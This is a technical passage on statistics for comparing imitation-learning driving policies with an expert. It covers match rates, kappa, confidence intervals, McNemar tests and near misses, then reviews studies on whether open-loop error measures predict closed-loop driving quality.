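### A worked example with 20 scenarios

Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two properties, avoiding collisions and staying within the speed limit. The expert neither collides nor speeds in 10 scenarios and does both in the other 10.

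| Expert's outcome | Imitator: uneventful | Imitator: collides only | Imitator: speeds only | Imitator: collides and speeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Collides and speeds | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The overall match rate is the share of scenarios in which both drivers have the same outcome, here $(8+5)/20 = 65\%$. The evaluator can also compute a match rate for each property. The drivers match on collisions in 13 scenarios (65%) and on speeding in all 20 (100%), so every mismatch is about collisions. The overall rate cannot exceed the lowest rate for a single property.

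To find out which outcomes the imitator reproduces, the evaluator needs a separate rate for each specification $\varphi$. Let $M_\varphi$ be the number of scenarios in which both drivers have outcome $\varphi$, and let $N^E_\varphi$ and $N^I_\varphi$ be the numbers in which the expert and the imitator have it. There are three possible denominators:

$$\frac{M_\varphi}{N^E_\varphi}, \qquad \frac{M_\varphi}{N^I_\varphi}, \qquad \frac{M_\varphi}{N^E_\varphi + N^I_\varphi - M_\varphi}$$

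| Outcome | Share of the expert's cases | Share of the imitator's cases | Share of cases of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful | 8/10 = 80% | 8/8 = 100% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Collides only | none | 0/2 = 0% | 0/2 = 0% |
| Speeds only | none | 0/5 = 0% | 0/5 = 0% |
| Collides and speeds | 5/10 = 50% | 5/5 = 100% | 5/10 = 50% |

Dividing the number of matches by the expert's cases shows how much of the expert's behaviour the imitator reproduces. An instructor who wants a model that makes all of a student's mistakes needs this rate. Dividing by the imitator's cases shows how far to trust the imitator's outcomes as predictions. An instructor who finds scenarios in which the imitator crashes can use this rate to judge how likely the student is to crash there too. For collisions at any speed, the imitator reproduces 5 of the expert's 10 (50%), and 5 of the imitator's 7 are correct predictions (71%).

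Either rate can be misleading by itself. A policy that crashes in every scenario reproduces all of the expert's crashes, and a policy that crashes only once, in the most obvious place, may match the expert in 100% of its crashes. Dividing the number of matches by the number of scenarios in which either driver has the outcome penalises both missed outcomes and false alarms.

Shah and colleagues use this last denominator to choose new training scenarios. They give each outcome a selection weight of one minus its rate. In the order of the table, the weights are 0.2, 1, 1 and 0.5, or about 7%, 37%, 37% and 19% when scaled to total 100%. An outcome that neither driver has had yet also gets a weight of 1, so the search for it continues.

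### Agreement beyond chance

Two unrelated drivers will have the same outcome in some scenarios by luck. If we shuffled the imitator's 20 outcomes at random among the scenarios, the expected match rate would be

$$p_e = \sum_\varphi \frac{N^E_\varphi}{N}\cdot\frac{N^I_\varphi}{N} = 0.5\times0.4 + 0.5\times0.25 = 0.325.$$

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed match rate $p_o$ has moved from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

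$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.65-0.325}{1-0.325} \approx 0.48$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to test whether people and image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures, which accuracy scores alone cannot show. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers marked every answer right or wrong, then calculated kappa, which they call error consistency, for pairs of observers. Networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other, but on two of the three kinds of altered picture, networks and people agreed little more than chance would predict.

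The method can be applied to driving by replacing "right" and "wrong" with "satisfied" and "broken". Geirhos and colleagues warn that making the same mistakes is necessary but not sufficient for two observers to be using the same strategy. For example, a student might hit a car because they misjudged its speed, while the imitator hits it because its inputs don't show the car.

Kappa is most useful when an event is rare. Suppose the expert collides in 5 of 100 scenarios. One imitator never collides, while another collides in 4 of those 5 scenarios and in 4 others. Both match the expert's collision outcome in 95% of scenarios, but kappa is 0 for the first and 0.59 for the second.

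*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using an observer who copies another's answers in some share of cases and answers at random in the rest. Kappa equals the share of copied answers if both observers make errors equally often, or if the observer being copied is right exactly half the time. In the 20-scenario example, the expert collides exactly half the time, and kappa for collisions alone is $(0.65-0.5)/0.5=0.30$. The imitator therefore agrees with the expert as often as a policy that copies the expert's outcome in 30% of scenarios and has random outcomes in the rest.

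Kappa cannot reach 1 when the two drivers have an outcome at different rates. In the example, the imitator drives uneventfully 8 times and collides while speeding 5 times, so it could match the expert in at most 13 scenarios. It does match in 13, so 0.48 is the highest kappa it could get without changing those counts. To raise its kappa, it would have to drive uneventfully or collide while speeding more often. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low agreement between people and networks in Geirhos and colleagues' study to a difference of this kind in their accuracy.

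Kappa is also uninformative if the expert never breaks a property. It is then zero for any imitator that breaks the property even once, and undefined for one that never does. The evaluator can instead report how often the imitator breaks it.

A kappa well below 1 can still be a good result, because people don't agree perfectly with each other. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about images, the best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the human consensus, while individual participants reached up to 0.63 with the other participants. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. For a driving policy, the natural comparison is how well the expert agrees with itself when it repeats the same scenarios.

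### Pooled and balanced averages

Shah and colleagues compared four imitators of the human-derived expert, each trained on additional scenarios chosen in a different way. Their own method is specification-guided sampling. The single-specification baseline searched for drives that broke any of the three properties, the individual-properties baseline searched for violations of each property separately, and the uniform baseline used random scenarios. The published table gives match rates as shares of the expert's cases. The pooled and balanced averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published table.

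| Expert's outcome | Drives | Specification-guided | Single specification | Individual properties | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful | 197 | 94% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Abrupt braking | 20 | 50% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Halt | 44 | 52% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| Halt, abrupt braking | 65 | 78% | 86% | 62% | 57% |
| Collision | 20 | 95% | 70% | 85% | 50% |
| Collision, abrupt braking | 20 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
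| Collision, halt | 94 | 80% | 79% | 61% | 66% |
| Collision, halt, abrupt braking | 40 | 23% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| **Pooled match rate** | 500 | 76.2% | 68.3% | 66.4% | 61.3% |
| **Balanced match rate** | | 64.6% | 43.3% | 48.8% | 36.4% |

Because the published rates are whole percentages, the averages could be off by up to half a point. Both have the form

$$\sum_\varphi w_\varphi\, m_\varphi,$$

where $m_\varphi$ is the match rate for outcome $\varphi$ and the weights $w_\varphi$ add up to 1. The pooled rate weights each outcome by its share of the drives, $N^E_\varphi/N$. The balanced rate gives each of the $K$ outcomes the same weight, $1/K$.

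Specification-guided sampling ranks first and uniform sampling last on both the pooled rate and the balanced average, but the order of the other two methods differs. The single-specification imitator has the higher pooled rate because it does much better on two common outcomes, halting with abrupt braking (86% against 62%) and colliding with a halt (79% against 61%), which together make up 159 of the 500 drives. The individual-properties imitator does better on four less common outcomes, by between 5 and 40 points. It has the higher balanced average because those outcomes count for half of that average, though they make up only a quarter of the drives.

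A policy that drove uneventfully in every scenario would have a pooled rate of 39.4% and a balanced rate of 12.5%. The uniform baseline's pooled rate is only 22 percentage points higher than this policy's.

The pooled rate is appropriate if the test set has the same mix of outcomes as the scenarios that matter to the user. Shah and colleagues' test set contains extra examples of rare outcomes, so its pooled rate does not describe ordinary random scenarios. The balanced rate is better for judging whether the imitator has learned the expert's whole range of behaviour, but it depends on how the properties divide that range into outcomes. Four of the eight outcomes involve a collision, so collisions account for half of the weight in the balanced rate. If an evaluator merged those four into one outcome, collisions would account for a fifth.

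Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a similar imbalance in *PlanContext*, which tests how driving models respond to changed navigation instructions. One of their six categories has 5,285 cases and another has 251, so they calculate a success rate for each category before averaging. Their main score is the geometric mean of two components, so it is zero if either component is zero. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, a geometric mean of the eight match rates would give all three baselines a score of zero, which is harsh when a single outcome with 20 drives can cause it.

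The single-specification imitator's high match rate on halts with abrupt braking may mean only that it halts and brakes hard too often, since 53% of its training drives ended that way. We can't rule this out from the published table, which doesn't record what the imitators did when they failed to match. For the same reason, we can't calculate kappa exactly, but the counts limit it to between about 0.67 and 0.70 for the specification-guided imitator and between 0.42 and 0.52 for the uniform one. The ranges for the other two imitators overlap, so we can't rank those two by kappa.

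### How uncertain the rates are

The specification-guided imitator matched 9 of the expert's 20 drives with a collision and abrupt braking but no halt. Another 20 drives with the same outcome might have given 6 matches or 12. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent drives, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

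with $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 9 matches in 20 drives, the interval is about 26% to 66%. The baselines matched none of these drives, which gives an interval of 0% to 16%. The difference is therefore fairly convincing, although neither rate is precise. A perfect record leaves doubt too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower 95% limit is still 83.2%, using a slightly more cautious method.

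An evaluator needs about 95 expert drives with a given outcome to estimate that outcome's match rate to within 10 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. Eight outcomes would take about 760 drives, or more if some drives had outcomes that already had enough.

The uncertainty of an average depends on its weights. If the number of expert drives per outcome is treated as fixed, the standard error is

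$$\sqrt{\sum_\varphi w_\varphi^2\,\frac{m_\varphi(1-m_\varphi)}{N^E_\varphi}}\,.$$

For the specification-guided imitator, this gives 95% intervals of roughly 73% to 79% for the pooled rate and 60% to 70% for the balanced rate. The balanced interval is wider mainly because two outcomes, each with only 20 drives and a match rate near 50%, account for almost 60% of that rate's variance.

The same calculation casts doubt on the order of the two middle methods. The single-specification imitator leads on the pooled rate by 1.9 points, with an interval of about −2 to 6 if we treat the two methods' results as independent. Under the same assumption, the individual-properties imitator leads on the balanced rate by 5.5 points, with an interval of about 0 to 11. This second interval is too narrow, because the formula assigns no uncertainty to an outcome that an imitator never matched.

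For kappa and other measures without a simple formula for a confidence interval, evaluators usually use a bootstrap. They draw scenarios at random from the test set, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, then recalculate the measure. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Language2Drive* (2026), a test of whether driving models follow instructions, computes intervals for balanced averages by resampling the scenes within each group before averaging the groups.

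A bootstrap cannot correct for an outcome with no matches, because resampling 20 mismatches always produces 20 mismatches. In Li and colleagues' results, three models never succeeded in the 334 cases where they should have followed a new route at once. Their main score, the geometric mean of this success rate and one other component, is therefore zero, with a published interval from zero to zero. But a true success rate of 1.1% is also consistent with no successes in 334 cases, and with 60% on the other component it would give a score of about 8.

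The bootstrap should also keep related scenarios together. Scenarios from the same recorded drive share traffic and road layout, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Li and colleagues therefore resample whole scenes, with every instruction tested in each. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate intervals by scene and again by driving log.

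Kappa takes more data to estimate than a simple match rate. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, its 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and they recommend at least 1,000. For the kappa of 0.48 from 20 scenarios, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.70.

None of these intervals accounts for how the results might change if the researchers trained the imitator again. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating driving planners, states that its own intervals reflect the choice of scenarios and describe a single training run. To conclude that one training method is better than another, researchers need to train several imitators with each.

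### Comparing two imitators on the same scenarios

When two imitators face the same scenarios, the ones where both match the expert, or both fail to, do not help to decide which is better. The McNemar test uses only the others. Let $b$ be the number of scenarios in which only the first imitator matches the expert, and $c$ the number in which only the second does. If they are equally good, each of these scenarios is like a coin toss, and

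$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose one imitator matches the expert in 340 of 500 scenarios and another in 320. The strength of the evidence depends on how much their matches overlap:

| Both match | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | $z$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
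| 300 | 40 | 20 | 140 | 2.58 | 0.01 |
| 220 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 1.35 | 0.18 |

The match rates are 68% and 64% in both rows. A reader cannot tell from those rates alone whether the difference is significant. Two imitators trained on mostly the same drives will probably succeed and fail in many of the same places, so a paired test is often more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals.

For small counts, evaluators can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In *LEAF* (2026), a study of robots that try to correct their own failures, one system solved 8 tasks that a second system failed, and the second solved 1 that the first failed. The probability of a split at least this uneven in nine fair tosses is $2\times(1+9)/2^9 = 0.039$.

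Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against this exact version because it is too conservative. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, its actual rate averaged only 2% across 9,595 settings. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For a split of 8 against 1, the mid-p value is $0.039-0.018=0.021$. The mid-p test's false-positive rate did not exceed 5% in any of the settings.

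Shah and colleagues' table doesn't include $b$ and $c$, but we can work them out when a baseline never matches. For collisions with abrupt braking and no halt, the specification-guided imitator matched 9 drives and each baseline matched none, so $b=9$ and $c=0$. The exact p-value is $2/2^9=0.004$, and the mid-p value is $1/2^9=0.002$.

Testing every outcome against every baseline makes false positives more likely. With eight outcomes and three baselines there are 24 tests, and the simplest correction multiplies each p-value by 24, which raises 0.004 to 0.096. Zhu and colleagues use Holm's method, which is less strict. Li and colleagues compared all 253 pairs of their 23 models. After correction, 193 pairs differed significantly, but among the models ranked second to seventh, the interval for the difference between each model and the next included zero. Much of the order near the top of their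 table could therefore be due to the choice of scenes.

The usual tests also assume that the evaluator fixed the number of scenarios in advance. Someone who checks the p-value after each drive and stops once it falls below 0.05 will too often find a difference where none exists. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes a test that allows repeated checks while controlling the rate of these errors. The test would be useful for drives on a test track rather than in a simulator.

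### Near misses

A match rate counts every mismatch equally, whether the two drives differed by centimetres or by a whole car length. For example, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests of the same self-driving software in a simulator and in a real car on a test track, where a pedestrian dummy hesitated while crossing the road. A run was safe if the centre of the car stayed more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

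If we treat the simulated car as the expert and the real one as the imitator, the verdicts matched in 5 of 8 track runs that were unsafe in simulation and in 14 of 15 that were safe. The pooled match rate is 83% and the balanced rate 78%. The distances behind some of these verdicts are less tidy:

| Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance on the track | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.91 m (unsafe) | 2.44 m (unsafe) | yes |
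| 1.91 m (unsafe) | 3.24 m (safe) | no |
| 4.78 m (safe) | 14.38 m (safe) | yes |
| 5.85 m (safe) | 1.94 m (unsafe) | no |

The verdicts in the first row match by a margin of 6 centimetres. If the threshold were 2.4 metres instead of 2.5, they would not match, and the match rate for unsafe cases would fall from 63% to 50%. In the third row, the verdicts match even though the distances differ by almost 10 metres.

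Reporting margins alongside verdicts makes such cases visible. *FixDrive* (2025), a method for repairing the driving behaviour of autonomous vehicles, flags a near miss when the margin falls below a user-chosen threshold $\delta$. An evaluator could similarly calculate the match rate twice, once for all scenarios and once for those in which the expert's margin is larger than $\delta$ in either direction. If the second rate is much higher, many mismatches are close calls. A sensible $\delta$ is the amount the expert's margin varies across repeats of the same scenario.

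Evaluators should use the expert's margin to choose which scenarios to exclude, so that every imitator is scored on the same ones. In one of their categories, Li and colleagues exclude cases where a model's response is too close to the threshold to classify. This exclusion depends on the model's own plans, so different models can be scored on different cases, and a model with many borderline plans may have some of its failures left out.

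Shah and colleagues' margins for collisions and halts never go below zero, so leaving out near misses would also remove every drive in which the expert hit the other car or stopped.

Margins also help when almost every drive gets the same verdict. Zhu and colleagues found that plans failed the NAVSIM benchmark's comfort check in only 0.14% of cases. Two drivers would match on that check nearly every time, even if one accelerated much more sharply than the other.

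### What to report

Readers can check a match rate, and compare it with others, only if its authors report:

- the exact formula and threshold for each property, and the rule that ends a drive
- how they chose the scenarios, and the number of expert drives with each outcome
- the full table of expert outcomes against imitator outcomes, including the mismatches
- the denominator for each rate and the weights in each average
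- kappa, the match rate of a policy that always has the most common outcome, and, if possible, how often the expert matches itself
- a 95% interval for each rate, whether they resampled scenarios or whole recordings, and how many imitators they trained with each method
- for each comparison of two imitators, the number of scenarios in which only one of them matched, and the total number of comparisons
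- the margins of both drivers, and the match rate without the expert's near misses

With eight outcomes, the full table has only 64 cells. Readers can use it to calculate kappa and every match rate described here without rerunning the simulator.

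## What experiments show about the two rankings

To find out whether action error and outcome matching rank policies differently, an evaluator has to measure both on the same policies. Shah and colleagues did this for 16 imitators at their simulated intersection. Larger studies have compared action error with how well policies drive, which is related to outcome matching but not the same.

### Sixteen imitators at one intersection

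The 16 imitators come from four experiments, each with four imitators of one expert. Within an experiment, the imitators share a network design (three layers of 256 units) and a training method. They differ only in how the researchers chose the additional training scenarios. The table gives each imitator's published L1 loss, then its pooled match rate, calculated from the published rates for each outcome.

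| Training scenarios | Human-derived expert, straight | Autopilot, straight | Autopilot, left turn | Autopilot, right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-guided | 0.059 / 76.2% | 0.044 / 75.4% | 0.066 / 72.4% | 0.052 / 69.9% |
| Individual properties | 0.063 / 66.4% | 0.057 / 66.8% | 0.083 / 59.1% | 0.056 / 61.1% |
| Single specification | 0.067 / 68.3% | 0.067 / 57.9% | 0.071 / 60.8% | 0.061 / 56.5% |
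| Uniform | 0.072 / 61.3% | 0.049 / 54.6% | 0.068 / 60.9% | 0.054 / 57.9% |

The specification-guided imitator has the lowest loss and the highest match rate in all four experiments, so it ranks first by both measures. The rankings differ only among the other three imitators. When the autopilot drives straight, for example, the uniform imitator ranks second by L1 loss and last by matching. Each experiment has six pairs of imitators, and four of the 24 pairs in total are ordered differently by the two measures.

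Three of these four disagreements could be due to chance, because the match rates differ by only two to three points. With 500 drives per experiment, the 95% interval for each difference is about four or five points either way, assuming the imitators' results are independent. The exception is the comparison between uniform sampling and individual properties for the autopilot driving straight. The uniform imitator has the smaller action error, 0.049 against 0.057, but its match rate is 12 points lower, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 16 points.

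Nearly all of that gap comes from the 132 drives in which the autopilot halted without colliding. The individual-properties imitator matched about 110 of them and the uniform imitator about 51. On the other 368 drives, they matched about 224 and 222 respectively. This fits the earlier example of the missed brake, which hardly changed the average error. Shah and colleagues did not break the loss down by outcome, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

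The contrast is stronger for the balanced match rate. The uniform imitator is last on that measure in all four experiments, although it ranks second by L1 loss in the three with the autopilot. In the two turning experiments, it trails the next imitator's balanced match rate by only about two points.

The size of the winner's lead also depends on the measure. In the left-turn experiment, the specification-guided imitator's loss is only 3% below the next best, but its match rate is more than 11 points higher.

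This is weak evidence for a general claim. All 16 imitators drove at one intersection, and in the turning experiments they controlled only the throttle. The tables give one figure for each imitator, with no spread over repeated training runs, and a gap of 0.002 in loss could easily reverse if the researchers retrained the networks.

Another concern is that the three properties that define the outcomes also guided the search for the winner's training scenarios, which partly explains its high match rate. But it also had the lowest L1 loss and the smallest average DTW distance in every experiment, and neither measure uses the properties. All the baselines except the uniform imitator also used the properties to search for violations. The four training sets therefore differed, by design, in their mix of outcomes, which makes action error and outcome matching more likely to disagree than they would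 be for imitators trained on similar data. A fairer test would score the same rollouts on a property that none of the methods used, such as staying within the speed limit.

### Early comparisons of error and driving quality

Studies with more models usually have no expert outcomes to compare with, so they test whether a policy with a small action error also gets a good rule score. This approximates a test of outcome matching only when the expert is competent.

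Codevilla and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2018, in the CARLA simulator. They found that two models with the same prediction error could differ greatly in how well they drove. Aich and colleagues point out that the comparison covered only steering, in CARLA's two simplest towns.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion using recorded human driving. Wang and colleagues report that it found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving quality, and that the best open-loop entry in that year's nuPlan competition drove poorly in closed loop. One of Dauner and colleagues' own planners shows how this can happen. According to *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), it got a high open-loop score by following the centre line of a lane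 while largely ignoring other road users.

nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives, produced an even more awkward result. A small network called AD-MLP got competitive displacement errors there without any camera input. It knew only how the car had been moving and the navigation command. About three quarters of nuScenes scenarios involve simple straight driving, according to Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, so a network can do well by continuing the car's current motion. On the more varied Bench2Drive recordings, AD-MLP's displacement error was by far the worst in Guo and colleagues' comparison, and it completed none of the 220 routes successfully. The trouble on nuScenes therefore came from the easy recordings as well as from the measure.

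### Displacement error across different models

Guo and colleagues list displacement errors and route success rates for 11 models on Bench2Drive. The displacement errors are averages over two-second plans from 50 recordings that the models did not train on. A route counts as a success if the car finishes in time without a traffic violation.

| Model | Displacement error (m) | Success rate | Driving Score |
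|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.62 | 35.0% | 63.5 |
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 | 16.4% | 45.8 |
| UniAD-Tiny | 0.80 | 13.2% | 40.7 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 15.0% | 42.4 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 31.2% | 62.4 |
| iPad | 0.97 | 35.9% | 65.0 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 33.1% | 64.2 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 15.0% | 40.7 |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 | 30.0% | 59.9 |
| TCP-traj without distillation | 1.96 | 20.5% | 49.3 |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 | 0.0% | 18.1 |

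The Spearman correlation, $\rho$, measures how well two rankings agree. Here it would be −1 if a smaller error always went with a higher score, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. For displacement error and Driving Score it is about −0.26, and without AD-MLP it is almost exactly zero. Displacement error separates AD-MLP, the one model with no view of the road, from the others, but is very little help in ranking the rest. The correlation between displacement error and success rate is similar, at −0.24.

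TCP and TCP-traj have the same displacement error, but their Driving Scores differ by 19 points. TCP-traj drives using only its planned path, while TCP also uses a second branch of the network that predicts the controls directly. Displacement error measures only the planned path, so it cannot reflect differences in how the car turns that path into steering and braking. Guan and colleagues list this among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

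Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison under the stricter CARLA protocol, using seven models, most of which also appear in the table above. UniAD had the lowest displacement error and the second-lowest Driving Score. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of −0.36 with a p-value of 0.43, but the figures in its table give −0.14. Neither value is distinguishable from zero, but seven models are too few to rule out a relationship. An approximate 95% interval around −0.14 runs from −0.8 to 0.7.

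### Rule scores on recorded scenes

The obvious remedy is to keep the recordings and replace the distance with rules, as NAVSIM's PDM Score does for a four-second plan. Wang and colleagues compared published PDM Scores with published Driving Scores on Bench2Drive for eight methods:

| Method | PDM Score | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
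| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

Here $\rho$ is 0.90, and only three of the 28 pairs of methods are in a different order. The interval is still wide, from about 0.5 to 0.98, but it excludes zero.

SafeDrive accounts for two of the three reversals. It has the best results of the eight methods for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, yet it falls from third place to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, because a car that drives too slowly incurs penalties or runs out of time. Their own data fit this explanation poorly, since SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3), the two methods that overtake it. Wang and colleagues also say that these Driving Scores come from the Bench2Drive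 protocol, which is more lenient about slow driving than CARLA's. Some of the reversal may be noise, because the differences between methods are seven and nine points and scores vary by about five from run to run.

The correlation has other weaknesses. The eight methods differ in their networks, sensors and training data, and a method with better resources may do well on both benchmarks for that reason alone. NAVSIM uses real camera images and Bench2Drive simulated ones, so developers normally train a separate network for each, as Guo and colleagues did. The 0.90 therefore supports the claim that a design that works well on one benchmark tends to work well on the other. This is weaker than the claim that a trained policy's PDM Score predicts how that same policy will drive. The 0.90 also can't safely be compared directly with the result for displacement error, because only three methods appear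 in both comparisons.

Wang and colleagues found that several simpler formulas rank the eight methods just as accurately. One multiplies the scores for collisions, staying on the road and progress, and leaves out time to collision and comfort. Progress alone gives a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collisions. All eight methods avoid at-fault collisions in about 98% or 99% of NAVSIM scenes, so their collision scores barely differ, even though collisions matter more to passengers than progress does.

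Löwens and colleagues tested whether a policy needs to see traffic to get a high PDM Score. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, one of the best models on NAVSIM, with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, which described the road but not the current traffic. DrivoR scored 93.7 with its cameras, 91.1 with only the stored information, and 72.9 with neither. The score of 91.1 would have put it in fourth place among Wang and colleagues' eight methods.

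The model could do this partly because its inputs included its own speed and acceleration. When the human had already begun to brake for a red light, the model only had to continue braking for four seconds. It also drove more cautiously in places where traffic is usually dense. Removing the cameras hurt performance much more on Bench2Drive, where the car drives a longer route and its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later.

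### Plans that work from the expert's position

Two studies from November 2026 avoid one of the weaknesses in Wang and colleagues' comparison by running released models, with unchanged weights, in several closed-loop simulators. These simulators reconstruct real streets from camera recordings and render new images as the car moves. In the first study, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, compared five existing models with their own, which gives the paper its name:

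| Model | NAVSIM PDM Score | AlpaSim (0 to 1) | HUGSIM (0 to 1) | Odyssey (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 13.6 |
| garage | 88.6 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 11.2 |

DrivoR has the highest PDM Score but comes no higher than fourth in any of the closed-loop simulators. The two models that lead on AlpaSim and Odyssey are near the bottom on NAVSIM, but they are the only two trained on AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes, and garage received extra route information. The other four failed completely in at least half of the AlpaSim scenes, so their scores there may reflect unfamiliar images as much as poor driving. Gao and colleagues decided not to calculate a correlation because there were so few models and their histories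 were so different.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the second study, by much of the same group, tested whether models can make an ordinary turn at a junction. On NAVSIM, four released models produced a successful plan for 86% to 95% of turns. When the same models drove closed-loop in the three simulators, they completed 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though this test was more lenient. A replay of the recorded human drive passed 88% to 100% of the turns, so most of the models' failures are also outcome mismatches with the human driver.

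The NAVSIM plans started at or near positions the human driver had reached. Gao and colleagues measured how the starting position affects garage's plans. The plans left a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames when they started from the human's positions inside AlpaSim junctions, and in 12% when they started from positions garage had reached by itself.

The researchers then moved or rotated the car during turns that a model normally completed, to see which errors cause failures. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways at the junction entry made it fail in 1 of 176 runs. Rotating it by 4 degrees made between a sixth and a third of the turns fail, but only when the car was rotated toward one side, and that side differed between models. An uncorrected heading error of 4 degrees puts a car 70 centimetres off its line within 10 metres.

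They also tried the reverse, correcting the plans in turns that a model normally failed. Each time the model produced a plan, they rotated it by the difference between the car's heading and the human's, typically less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued 3. The two changes are equally large under an error measure that ignores direction.

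A closed-loop result depends on the simulator, though. WA-JEPA completed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM but only 9% on AlpaSim. Five models had a simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% elsewhere. Since closed-loop results can differ this much between simulators, an open-loop measure is not necessarily wrong when its results conflict with those of one closed-loop test.

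### Eighty-two versions of one model

Differences in network design, training data and simulator complicate all of these comparisons. Aich and colleagues reduced these differences by testing 82 versions of one model, TransFuser, which drives using a camera and a laser scanner. The versions differed in the part of the network that processes images, whether they used the laser scanner, and how long they had trained. They also made some versions worse with dropout, which randomly switched off 10% to 30% of the network's units while it drove. Each version drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres.

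Aich and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between each open-loop measure and the Driving Score. The correlation is 1 or -1 if the points lie on a straight line, and its square is the share of the variation in Driving Score that a straight-line prediction explains.

Two of the measures came from an earlier study by Codevilla and colleagues, in which both had predicted success well. Quantized classification error sorts steering into left, straight and right, and counts how often the imitator and expert fall into different groups. Its correlation with the Driving Score was only 0.22. Thresholded relative error counts the states in which the steering error is more than 10% of the expert's steering angle. The threshold is 0.05 when the expert steers at 0.50 but only 0.002 when the expert steers at 0.02, so small wobbles on a straight road also count as errors. Its correlation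 was 0.56. The displacement error at the end of the planned path did better than both, and the best existing measure had a correlation of about 0.61, which explains 37% of the variation.

Aich and colleagues' own measure, uncertainty-weighted error, gives more weight to states in which the imitator is unsure what to do:

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{t}\beta_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\,\ell_t\big(a_i,\pi_\theta(s_i)\big)$$

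Here each $\ell_t$ is an ordinary error, such as the absolute or squared difference, and $\beta_t$ is its weight. To get the uncertainty $u_i$, the evaluator runs the network several times on the same state with dropout on and calculates the variance of its predictions. With $\gamma=1$, an error in a state with a variance of 0.04 counts four times as much as an equal error in a state with a variance of 0.01. The idea is that the imitator's predictions will vary more in rare and difficult situations, so the measure can emphasise these situations without anyone labelling them.

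Uncertainty-weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score, which explains 48% of the variation. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the disagreement between several separately trained networks. A model might be able to lower its weighted error by being more certain about everything. To test how much the choice of weights mattered, they also used one model's weights for all versions, and the correlation stayed at 0.67 or 0.73, depending on which model supplied the weights.

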